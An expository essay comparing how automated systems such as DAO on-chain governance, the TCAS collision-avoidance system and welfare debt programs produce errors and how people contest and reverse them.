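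An American case ended better for someone who had deliberately exploited a program. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts, and borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings. He said he had used the platform legally and as designed. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation, but the trial judge overturned the verdicts in May 2025 because prosecutors had brought the manipulation charges in the wrong district and had not proved, on the fraud charge, that he had lied. The platform had lent to him automatically and had no rules against what he did. The reasoning might help someone like The DAO's attacker against a charge of fraud, which requires deception. It would not decide a claim for theft or a lawsuit by investors to recover their money.

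The hardest cases for a court are programs that nobody controls. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix users' ether to hide where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it. The law let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons, but in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the contracts Tornado Cash's developers could no longer change were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had meanwhile charged two of the developers. A court could punish them, but no order against them would have stopped the program.

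## Token votes that execute themselves

In on-chain governance, the members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) vote on a proposal that contains program code, and if it passes, a smart contract runs the code. This removes the step in which a company's managers carry out a plan that shareholders have approved, when they can question a mistake or refuse to act if they think the plan is illegal. Lending services, exchanges and entire networks use such votes to change their rules and spend their money.

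### From proposal to execution

A proposal contains a description for members to read and instructions for the contract to run. Members usually have one vote for each token they hold, and they can delegate their votes to someone who follows the debates more closely. The proposal passes if it has majority support and the number of votes reaches a minimum, called the quorum. A timelock then holds the approved instructions for a fixed period. After that, in most systems, anyone can send the transaction that runs them, so execution doesn't depend on any officer's signature.

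Holders of the ARB token, for example, govern Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. The timetable below, for a change to the network's core software, comes from a 2026 proposal reproduced by Goverland, a website for DAO votes.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 1 week |
| Opinion poll | 1 week |
| Wait before voting opens | 3 days |
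| Binding vote | 14 days |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 days |
| Sending the result to Ethereum | at least 1 week |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 days |
| Total | about 49 days |

The waiting periods after the vote give people who dislike a change time to move their money elsewhere. If a proposal reaches its quorum only in the last two days of voting, voting continues for up to two more days, which makes it harder for a large holder to win by voting at the last moment.

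The opinion poll in the second week is only a signal. It contains no code, so its result doesn't take effect automatically. Many DAOs rely entirely on such polls and leave a human team to pay out the money or change the software. Even if the team firmly promises to follow the result, the vote is advisory. The coin vote before Ethereum's 2016 fork was also a signal. Arbitrum DAO's constitution similarly distinguishes on-chain actions, which its governance contracts carry out directly, from off-chain actions, which happen by other means.

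### Compound's seven-day wait

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum that rewards lenders and borrowers with its own token, COMP. In September 2021 its members approved proposal 62, which changed how the service divided these rewards. Within hours of the new code taking effect, some users found they could claim millions of dollars' worth of COMP.

For each currency that people could lend, the program kept a counter that rose as rewards built up. It was supposed to record the counter's reading when a user joined and pay according to how far the counter had risen since. For currencies with no rewards, the counter was still at its starting value, which was a very large number. The new code should have recorded a newcomer's reading whenever the counter was at or above its starting value, but it did so only when the counter was above it. For the users it missed, the program used a first reading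 of zero, so it calculated their rewards as if the counter had risen all the way from zero since they joined.

Users' deposits were safe, but the faulty contract held about 280,000 COMP, worth some $80 million. Robert Leshner, founder of the company behind Compound, said publicly that nobody could switch off the reward payments. A small group could pause certain functions, such as new borrowing, but not those payments. Any repair needed a new proposal, with two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock. While members waited, someone used a function open to everyone to move about 200,000 more COMP from a reserve into the faulty contract. The repair took effect about ten days after the error.

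Leshner asked people to return the tokens and keep 10 percent as a reward. He also threatened to tell the tax authorities about anyone who kept more, and later apologised. Some users returned their tokens, though no rule required them to.

The timelock is supposed to give members a last chance to examine what they have approved. Nobody noticed the error during the delay before proposal 62 took effect, and the delay before the repair let the payments continue.

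### A vote with borrowed tokens

Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar, had the opposite problem in April 2022. Its ordinary votes took days, but a two-thirds majority could pass and immediately execute an emergency proposal posted at least a day earlier.

The attacker posted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves and waited a day. They then took out flash loans, which need no collateral because the whole transaction, including the loan, fails unless the borrower repays before it ends. With about $1 billion in borrowed money, the attacker acquired more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the lenders in one transaction. Sigma Prime, a blockchain security firm, puts the attacker's profit at $77 million. The attacker sent the proceeds through Tornado Cash.

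The code ran as written, and the vote was valid under its rules. Sigma Prime attributes the attack to the lack of a delay in emergency votes. A timelock would have let the other members see the result before it took effect. Many DAOs also count votes by the tokens people held at an earlier time, so tokens borrowed during the vote don't count.

Yet the same weakness recurred in 2026. Bitcoinist reports that an attacker took about $1.58 million by proposing, passing and executing a measure within a single block at a project called Token of Power, which had no timelock.

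### Collateral sold for nothing

MakerDAO's crisis in March 2020 began with an automatic auction. MakerDAO governed Dai, another cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar. People could create Dai by locking up ether as collateral, and a program auctioned the ether if its value fell below 150 percent of their debt.

Suppose someone owes 5,000 Dai and has locked up 50 ether. If ether falls to $140, the collateral is worth $7,000, or 140 percent of the debt, and the auction begins. It has to raise the debt plus a 13 percent penalty, or 5,650 Dai. If bidders pay the market price, the program sells about 40 ether and returns the other 10 to the borrower. But if the only bid is zero, the bidder gets all 50 ether, the borrower gets none back, and 5,000 Dai remain in circulation with no collateral behind them.

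On March 12, 2020, ether lost more than 40 percent of its value. A rush to trade drove transaction fees up sharply, and most automated bidders could not get their bids through. A few bid zero and won because nobody outbid them in the ten minutes allowed, receiving ether worth about $8.3 million.

No official could cancel the sales, as an American stock exchange might have done. The system covered its missing Dai by creating and selling new MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, and the new tokens reduced every existing holder's share. MKR holders also voted to lengthen the auctions. Under normal conditions the borrowers would have got part of their ether back, but in September 2020 the MKR holders voted against compensating them.

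MKR holders had a case for refusing, since the borrowers had accepted the auction rules and the holders had already paid for the missing Dai. But the vote was the closest thing to an appeal that the borrowers had within the system. If the borrowers had won, the voters would probably have had to pay, whereas a tribunal member who rules against a government department does not personally pay the refund.

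### Cheap votes in 2026

The cost of taking over a DAO depends on the price of its tokens and how many members vote, and the reward depends on what its contracts control. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens worth 10 cents each, a quorum of 4 percent, and members who rarely vote. An attacker may be able to win with 4 million tokens, which cost $400,000. If the treasury holds $5 million in other currencies, the attack pays, and the attacker can still sell the tokens afterwards for whatever they fetch.

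Four attacks in 2026 followed roughly this pattern.

| DAO | Month | Reported cost of the votes | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | July | about $4 million | about $20 million |
| Term Labs | August | $951 | about $8.5 million |
| Neutron | September | $20,200 | $1.8 million |
| Hifi Finance | October | unknown | about $1 million |

The losses are better established than the attackers' costs. BonkDAO, which manages a joke cryptocurrency called BONK, confirmed that attackers bought a large amount of the token and voted to send themselves money from its treasury. The $4 million cost figure comes from an outside estimate, not from BonkDAO, according to Antipov (2026), in *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO*. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) relies on a single blockchain researcher for its account of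 the Hifi attack. In that account, a last-minute ballot gave the attacker control, and then the attacker created 25 million new governance tokens and someone moved users' collateral.

Neutron was a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode in June, so few people can have wanted its tokens, and votes had become cheap. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that two applications that token holders could control still held $9.5 million. The attacker kept only part of the money because the companies that maintain the neighbouring Cosmos Hub network stopped it for all users for about 24 hours. During the pause, they moved some 1.73 million units of the network's currency from the attacker's wallet to one that a group of them controlled.

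The Term Labs attack is the most troubling because the lending service had safeguards. Proposals affecting its vaults, which pool depositors' money, faced a seven-day delay, and depositors could veto them. According to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), these controls apparently did not stop the attack. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) reports the low cost of the votes. Depositors had to notice a proposal to veto it, and those who had left their money with a professional manager may have had little reason to read every one. As with Michigan's unanswered questionnaires, failing to respond counted against the people affected.

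Cheap votes may not be the whole explanation. DeFiprime's *Term Finance* (2026) noted that nobody had established why an address without special rights could submit such a change, and that Term had not published a post-mortem. Rekt's *Term Labs* reports that the company permanently shut down its Meta Vaults.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

A delay long enough for members to examine a proposal is usually too long in an emergency, so many DAOs have given a small group the power to act at once. Arbitrum's token holders elect a Security Council of 12 members (Arbitrum DAO, *Security Council*). *AIP 6* (Arbitrum Foundation, 2023) sets elections for six of the seats every six months. Any nine members can change the network's core contracts without a vote or a delay.

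Some of this work is routine. In May 2026 the council fixed a flaw in one of Arbitrum's own timelock contracts less than three days after an alert from the Arbitrum Foundation, according to the council's notice *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). A normal proposal would have taken seven weeks and revealed the flaw to potential attackers in the meantime.

The council has also used its power to take money out of other people's accounts. In April 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, an Ethereum investment service, and moved about 30,766 ether of the proceeds, worth about $70 million, to Arbitrum. Normally only someone with an account's private key, a secret number that works like a signature, can move what it holds. To move the ether without the attackers' key, the council replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could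 make a message appear to come from any account. In the same transaction, it sent a transfer in the attackers' name to an address that only a DAO vote can unlock, then restored the original contract.

On October 30 it did the same with money from a $6.3 billion theft from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) lists 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, which Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, values at $30 million together. The ARB also carried votes, about half of the 150 million needed for the lowest quorum Arbitrum allows for a change to its core software. At early November prices, 150 million ARB would have cost only about $23 million, although buying so many would have raised the price and other members could have voted against the buyer.

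The council can freeze the money but leaves the members to decide whether to release it. On November 5, Binance asked the members to return the money, promising to put it towards customer losses that Binance had covered. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance also offered unlimited compensation to council members and others if the transfer led to claims against them. By December 2 the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour, enough for a quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on December 4, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, so the money could not move before about December 22.

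### When a court writes to a DAO

If a group of people can move the money, a court can give them orders. After the KelpDAO freeze, DAO members voted in a signal poll, with 91 percent support, to give the ether to a relief fund for the theft's victims. But The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that a court order had already restricted the transfer. The attackers were North Korean, and people who had won earlier US judgments against North Korea wanted the ether as payment. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served a restraining notice on the DAO by posting it in the DAO's forum.

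The two groups had competing claims that could not be resolved by code. The court let the members hold a binding vote on moving the ether to Aave LLC, a company connected with one of the affected lending services. The Arbitrum Foundation wrote in the same thread that voting would not breach the notice and that the restriction would still apply to the ether once Aave LLC held it. The sponsors rewrote their proposal accordingly.

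The Binance case in Abu Dhabi has followed a similar course. On December 1, Binance's lawyer told the court that the exchange had reached an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Binance must keep any returned assets separate until their ownership is settled. Neither court could have done much about Tornado Cash's contracts, because they can't be changed.

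### Does a council bring discretion back?

Critics say a council restores the power of a few people to decide whose transactions stand, which the code was meant to remove. Capozzalo and Russo (2026), in *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, quote Michael Egorov, founder of the exchange Curve, as saying that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". The council froze a thief's funds in April, but it could next freeze those of a dissident or anyone else named in a government's order. Robby Greenfield, replying to the council's announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), supported the freeze but noted that the power to impersonate accounts was not limited to recovering stolen money.

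Defenders reply that the council's powers are public, that token holders can replace its members, and that frozen money stays put until a vote releases it. The investor Haseeb Qureshi said that decentralization was "not a suicide pact". On this view, people who don't want the protection of such a council can use a network other than Arbitrum.

The reply is strongest on openness. Anyone can look up what Arbitrum's council may do, and the council must report its actions, whereas an Australian pensioner could not have found out why an assessor was unable to raise their care budget. However, the law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), suggests that many users may not have known about the power and may be surprised by it. It also warns that a mistaken trace could lead a council to take money from an innocent person, who would learn of it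 only afterwards and would then have to persuade the council or a court of the mistake.

Even when the council's power to freeze money is public, the rules for using it may not be. After the April freeze, forum members asked what conditions would justify another one, who could request it and how soon a vote had to follow. Capozzalo and Russo want objective triggers, a compulsory vote within a fixed time, and automatic return of the money if the vote fails. US stock exchanges adopted similar standing rules for cancelling trades after the flash crash. Fixed criteria would reduce the council's flexibility, and thieves could plan around them, but account holders would know in advance when the council might intervene.

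Elections offer weaker protection than they seem to, because they can remove a member who abused the power but cannot recover what the council took. The voters are also token holders, whose low turnout made other DAOs cheap to capture. The staggered terms help, since an attacker who won all six seats in one election would still be three short of the nine needed to act.

It may be easier to deceive a council than to buy its seats. One group of attackers posed as a trading firm, met people at conferences who worked on the exchange Drift, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to gain trust. They eventually got Drift's security council to sign approvals that worked like a blank cheque. On April 1, 2026, the attackers used these approvals to take about $285 million in 12 minutes. Drift had no timelock to delay such actions, so the council's ability to act quickly helped the attackers.

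A council can also be limited to blocking proposals. ENS, which manages readable names for blockchain accounts, created such a council because its treasury was large relative to the number of members who voted. The council could stop an approved proposal that was malicious or broke the DAO's constitution, but could not propose or start anything itself. If attackers captured it, they could block every proposal, including one to abolish the council, but after two years anyone could end its power. Such a council might have saved BonkDAO's treasury if a timelock had given it time to act. It could not have stopped Compound's payments, because that required new code, or recovered anything for Binance.

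## Collision warnings that pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Airliners around the world carry it in case air traffic controllers fail to keep them apart. Pilots call the instruction a "resolution advisory", but they must follow it even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. The rule came after a collision in 2002 that killed 71 people.

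### From a radio signal to an instruction

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the change from one reply to the next gives the closing speed. Dividing distance by closing speed gives the time left until the two are closest. Two airliners seven nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots cover a mile every five seconds, so they have 35 seconds. A fast jet needs a warning at a greater distance than a slow light aircraft does, and using time instead of distance allows for this. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, credits the idea to the American scientist John Morrel, who proposed it in 1956.

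Warnings come in two stages. A traffic advisory, usually 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. The resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with the longer times at higher altitudes. The pilot should start responding within five seconds, typically by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. A resolution advisory never includes a turn, because TCAS cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough.

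If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". If both crews comply for 25 seconds, the aircraft end up about 1,250 feet further apart, whereas if both descend at the same rate, the vertical distance between them doesn't change.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was covering two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar and telephone systems, and he did not know that his screen had stopped displaying conflict alerts. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to phone him.

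The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" |
| 43 | Controller: descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" |
| 29 | Controller: descend faster | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

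The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when TCAS instructed them to climb. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend, which ended the discussion. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. They reported this 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not notice the message. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and collided at 34,890 feet.

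The controller could not have known what instructions TCAS had given either crew, because the system did not send them to the ground. The Tupolev's crew had a warning to climb, but they seem not to have considered that the other aircraft had very probably been instructed to descend.

### What the rules said in 2002

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flying rules, had given pilots conflicting guidance. Its operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to decide how to resolve a conflict. A separate annex, which mostly contained technical specifications, warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. ICAO was clearest in training guidance it sent to member states in 1997, which stated that if a controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions, "the pilot should follow the RA" (the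 resolution advisory).

The Tupolev's manual was also inconsistent. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a crew could easily take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

A near miss over Japan had exposed the problem 17 months earlier. On January 31, 2001, a controller told a Boeing 747 to descend at about the same time as TCAS told it to climb. Its crew obeyed the controller, while the crew of the other aircraft, a DC-10, followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots avoided a collision only by swerving at the last moment, and the violent manoeuvre injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft. EUROCONTROL was already preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the Überlingen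 collision happened. The bulletin's first example was a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

### Priority over the controller

In October 2002 the German investigators urged ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said. ICAO rewrote its procedures to say that pilots "shall follow the RA [resolution advisory] even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction (quoted in EUROCONTROL, 2007). The same duty appears in national law, for example in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it clear of the other aircraft until the conflict is over.

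Pilots may refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings also take precedence over TCAS. But pilots may no longer disregard TCAS just because they can see the other aircraft, as German guidance once allowed. They may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the other crew may be about to follow an instruction of their own. A pilot who cannot comply may do nothing, but must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

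TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's because the two aircraft's units have already coordinated them, and a controller who redirects one crew without knowing this can undo the plan for both. This reason holds even if the computer is no better a judge than the controller. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but thought that the pilot had no better basis for it than TCAS could provide.

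TCAS cannot, however, detect an aircraft whose transponder is not working. In September 2006, an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil after the jet's transponder stopped working without its crew noticing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but it could not warn either crew, and all 154 people on the airliner died.

### Designing for a pilot who does not comply

The version of TCAS on both aircraft at Überlingen could have switched the Boeing's instruction from "descend" to "climb" only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two stayed closer than that as they descended together. According to EUROCONTROL, eight more cases of this kind occurred in European airspace in the following five years.

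Engineers corrected the fault in version 7.1, whose specifications appeared in 2008. This version checks whether its own aircraft is moving as instructed. If one crew is not complying, TCAS reverses the other crew's instruction, for example to "climb, climb now", and changes the first crew's instruction to match what they are already doing. It can do this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the original instruction, giving the crew time to obey, and at least four remain before the closest approach. With the timings at Überlingen, these limits would have left about 22 seconds in which TCAS could have instructed the Boeing to climb.

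Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old phrase meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. Researchers found 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005.

### How often pilots follow the instructions

EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS Mode Selection and Serviceability* (2021) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft transmit details of each advisory to radar stations, so the study could compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. Pilots had correctly followed 55 percent of initial advisories after eight seconds and 54 percent after 12. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), a presentation of the findings, reports that compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never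 exceeded 30 percent and that up to 22 percent of responses were in the wrong direction. The overall figure is higher, probably because most advisories only tell the crew to level off, which many crews were about to do anyway.

The figure of nearly half includes responses that were too weak or too strong, so it overstates how many pilots refused to obey. HindSight (2020), an air safety magazine, also cautions that radar data arrive with a delay. Responses in the wrong direction are harder to explain in these ways. EUROCONTROL attributes inappropriate responses mainly to pilots who misread or misheard the instruction, gave priority to a controller, or relied on their own judgement.

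An older study, cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), found that 64 percent of pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 23 percent moved in the wrong direction. Some of the 23 percent may have been flying by sight. The 2011 paper attributes these responses partly to a mismatch between real pilots and the pilot assumed in the design, who waits exactly five seconds and then performs the manoeuvre precisely. It also attributes them to frequent false alarms. In Europe, more than two-thirds of advisories occur while the aircraft are still as far apart as controllers must keep them. Many involve an aircraft climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude. The autopilot is about to level off, but TCAS does not have that information, so it calculates that the climb will continue. A crew that has seen several such warnings may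 well be slower to act on a real one.

Ignoring an advisory can be dangerous. EUROCONTROL examined 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close together en route. In two of the seven most serious, a crew did not follow its TCAS advisory, and only luck prevented a collision.

How much TCAS reduces the risk therefore depends heavily on the pilots. In simulations that left out problems such as poor tracking data, the logic of version 7.1 cut the risk of a mid-air collision to 4.9 percent of what it would otherwise be. A 2002 European study estimated that fitting TCAS to an individual aircraft cuts its collision risk by a factor of more than three, however many other aircraft have it. Requiring pilots to obey TCAS achieves much less than it could because so many respond badly. Some Airbus aircraft avoid this problem by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

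### ACAS X and the cost of a false alarm

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a set of rules with fixed thresholds. For its successor, ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has funded since 2009, they specified what the system should avoid and had a computer work out when to issue each instruction.

The designers assign a penalty to every bad outcome. A collision has the largest penalty, and an unnecessary alert or a change of direction partway through a manoeuvre has a much smaller one. A statistical model describes how the aircraft are likely to move. Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the possible outcomes, finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The results go into a large table, where the aircraft's computer looks them up about once a second during flight.

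Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the risk of collision is 1 percent without an alert and 0.1 percent with one, the expected penalty is 100 points without the alert and 20 with it (10 for the remaining risk and 10 for the alert itself), so the system issues the alert. If the risks are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the expected penalty is 10 points without an alert and 15 with one, so the system doesn't issue one, although it would make the flight slightly safer. People still decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent a collision, but they now do so by setting the penalties.

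ACAS X also differs in weighing the range of positions and speeds that each aircraft might have, rather than relying on a single best estimate. Some of this uncertainty arises because aircraft report their altitude in steps, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that a tracking system must allow for the resulting errors.

European researchers compared the version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, with TCAS in a simulation of 12 million flight hours. ACAS Xa issued 638 advisories, compared with 1,624 for TCAS, and lowered the collision risk by 16 to 24 percent. When one pilot did not comply, the safety benefit was about 47 percent. TCAS was still more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa issued advisories in only 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS, although this did not reduce safety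 in the simulations. Fewer false alarms might also make pilots more willing to comply, but a simulation cannot establish whether they would.

Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL wrote that it was unclear when the first aircraft would use it, because some components still needed approval.

### Why nobody can appeal in time

A collision warning works only if the pilot acts at once, whereas a trading halt gives people time to think. A pilot who asks the controller for a second opinion may use up the seconds needed to avoid the other aircraft. The crew also cannot tell whether an advisory is necessary, because according to EUROCONTROL, only a later analysis of the data can reliably settle that.

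People therefore have to guard against errors before and after the flight. American and European standards bodies jointly write the specifications that manufacturers must meet before regulators will certify their equipment. All four companies that make TCAS use the same collision avoidance logic so that any two units can coordinate, which means a flaw in the logic affects every aircraft with that version. Developers look for flaws by running the logic through many simulated encounters.

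Pilots must tell the controller when an advisory takes them off their assigned path. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* recommends that airlines also use flight recordings to check how crews responded. The crash at Überlingen destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators recovered data on both aircraft from a memory chip in the Tupolev's computer. German law limits such investigations to preventing future accidents and leaves others to assign blame, which may have helped the investigators obtain evidence from people as well. The Zurich controller gave four interviews and answered every question.

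The system for learning from errors has gaps. Europe has no comprehensive statistics on how often advisories occur, and about 1.4 percent of flights in its busiest airspace operate with TCAS out of service, which the rules allow for a limited time. Redesign is also slow because at least 25,000 aircraft carry the equipment. Europe did not require version 7.1 on all large civil aircraft until December 2015, almost 15 years after the near miss over Japan, and for most of that time crews had to obey a system with a known flaw.

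## What the cases share and where they differ

The tables below compare the main cases. The stock exchange example is the incorrect price bands of June 2024, and the aviation example is the fault that kept TCAS from reversing an instruction when one crew did not comply.

| Case | Source of the authority | Could staff override? | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Deeming provision; Cabinet approval of the plan | No check before notices went out | Public criticism, tribunal rulings |
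| Michigan | The agency's own software specification | No | Staff warnings, pressure from a congressman, lawsuits |
| Arkansas | State rule, with federal approval | No | Cuts in care, then a lawsuit |
| Idaho | State department's formula | Two managers, for "health and safety" only | Lawyers' examination of the data |
| Tennessee | State Medicaid programme | Not before overnight decisions | Appeals and a lawsuit |
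| Aged care | Act, minister's rules, department's manual | Not for funding levels | Complaints, then the Ombudsman |
| US exchanges | Exchange rules with SEC approval | Could add pauses, not waive them | Absurd prices on screen |
| The DAO | Terms on the fund's website | No | Theft visible on the ledger |
| Compound | Token holders' vote | No | Users able to claim millions |
| MakerDAO | Auction rules that borrowers accepted | No | Winning bids of zero |
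| Parity | Code shared by all the wallets | No | Wallets that no longer worked |
| TCAS | International and national flying rules | Only if obeying would endanger the aircraft | Near miss and collision |

The next table shows how people could contest a result, and how long it took before someone undid it for everyone affected.

| Case | Route of contest | First harm to general reversal | What people got back |
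|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Internal review, tribunal, Federal Court | 4 years 10 months | About A$708 million by the first settlement, plus compensation |
| Michigan | Appeal within 30 days, lawsuits | 3 years 10 months | More than $20.8 million, plus a $20 million settlement |
| Arkansas | Internal appeal, state and federal courts | 2 years 4 months (state-wide ban) | No known repayment |
| Idaho | Hearing without power over the budget, federal court | About 3 years (general freeze on cuts) | Earlier budgets |
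| Tennessee | Appeal to the agency, federal court | None so far | Backdated coverage in some cases |
| Aged care | Request for review within 28 days | None so far | New decisions in 132 cases |
| US exchanges | Exchange's own ruling, without appeal | Same day | Money and shares from cancelled trades |
| The DAO | Public debate and a coin vote | 33 days | 97.3% of the refunds claimed by late 2017 |
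| Compound | New token vote | None; about 10 days to stop the payments | Whatever users chose to return |
| MakerDAO | Token vote | None | Nothing |
| Parity | Coin vote on a fork | None | Nothing |
| TCAS | None in flight | Almost 15 years (corrected logic across Europe) | Not possible |

These times cover both undoing a wrong result and correcting the rule behind it, and an institution can be quick at one and slow at the other. An exchange can cancel a wrong trade within hours, but the exchanges needed 11 months to correct the opening-price rule that caused most of the halts in August 2015. Michigan's agency stopped its automatic findings after 22 months, then took two more years to go through the old ones.

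### Why reversal took hours, weeks or years

Institutions may act faster when the people who lose have influence. The brokers who lose money on a bad trade are members of the exchange, and The DAO held 14 percent of all ether, so many Ethereum users had a stake in the rescue. Welfare recipients had little money and often did not know they could object. Parity fits this explanation worst, because its users' ether stayed locked despite the firm's connections. The number of people invested in The DAO seems to have mattered more than wealth or connections.

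A public rule should also speed up correction, because outsiders can check a result against it. Disputes over cancelled trades are mostly arithmetic because the thresholds are published. In Idaho, nobody outside the department could see how bad the data were until lawyers obtained them in a lawsuit. MakerDAO fits this pattern worst, since its borrowers permanently lost their collateral even though the auction rules were public. Publishing a rule makes errors easier to prove, but someone must still be able and willing to correct them.

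The reach of a ruling seems to matter more. An exchange can cancel every wrong trade in a stock with one decision, and Ethereum's fork moved all the disputed ether at once. Some 29 tribunal rulings went against Robodebt, but each changed only the case it decided. In Arkansas, too, the losers were poor and the cuts reduced what the state spent on them, but a state judge could ban the formula for everyone, and did so in about half the time it took Australia to announce refunds. Idaho is the exception. The court's rulings covered everyone in the programme, but people there are still waiting for a fair system, since a judge can stop a formula in a day but usually cannot write a new one.

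Finally, an operator that gains from an error, or expects to, has less reason to look for it. Australia's government expected Robodebt to save money, though Garbutt-Young puts its eventual cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Michigan could add large penalties to its claims. An exchange, by contrast, is neither the buyer nor the seller in the trades it cancels. This explanation fits TCAS worst. No airline, manufacturer or regulator gained from a collision, but the correction took longer than any other in the table because engineers had to agree on new logic and airlines had to install it.

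A dozen cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially because the welfare cases combine nearly all the conditions for delay. A deadline may explain as much as any of these factors. Exchanges and The DAO's rescuers had to act before the assets moved out of reach, but no similar deadline forced a decision about Robodebt or Parity.

### Where the faults lay

The Robodebt and Michigan programs worked as their designers intended. Their faults were rules that treated an average or an unanswered letter as proof, and a lack of legal authority. In Idaho and Tennessee, much of the trouble came from the data. Arkansas had two unrelated faults, an inadequate public notice and errors in the code, and lost in state court because of the notice.

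On the blockchains, the fault was more often in the program itself, as with The DAO and Compound. (MakerDAO's auctions are closer to the welfare cases, since the program correctly carried out a rule that let a bid of zero win.)

Software testing would therefore have caught only some of these faults. A tester who compared Robodebt's output with its specification would have found no error. Government lawyers found the problem by comparing the plan with the statute.

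A person applying Robodebt's rule would have produced the same kind of false debts, but far fewer. Officers had previously carried out about 20,000 manual investigations a year. At that pace, they would have needed more than 21 years to reach the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts, even if every investigation had led to an unlawful debt. That would have left much more time for complaints and tribunal rulings to take effect.

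People may also resist a rule they think is too harsh, as some of Michigan's staff did, but their resistance is an unreliable protection if they have no power to depart from the rule.

When the program contained an error, a human in the same role would have been a much better safeguard. A fund's treasurer would be very unlikely to pay out the same member's share 20 times in a row, and a clerk would question a reward of several million dollars for someone who had just joined.

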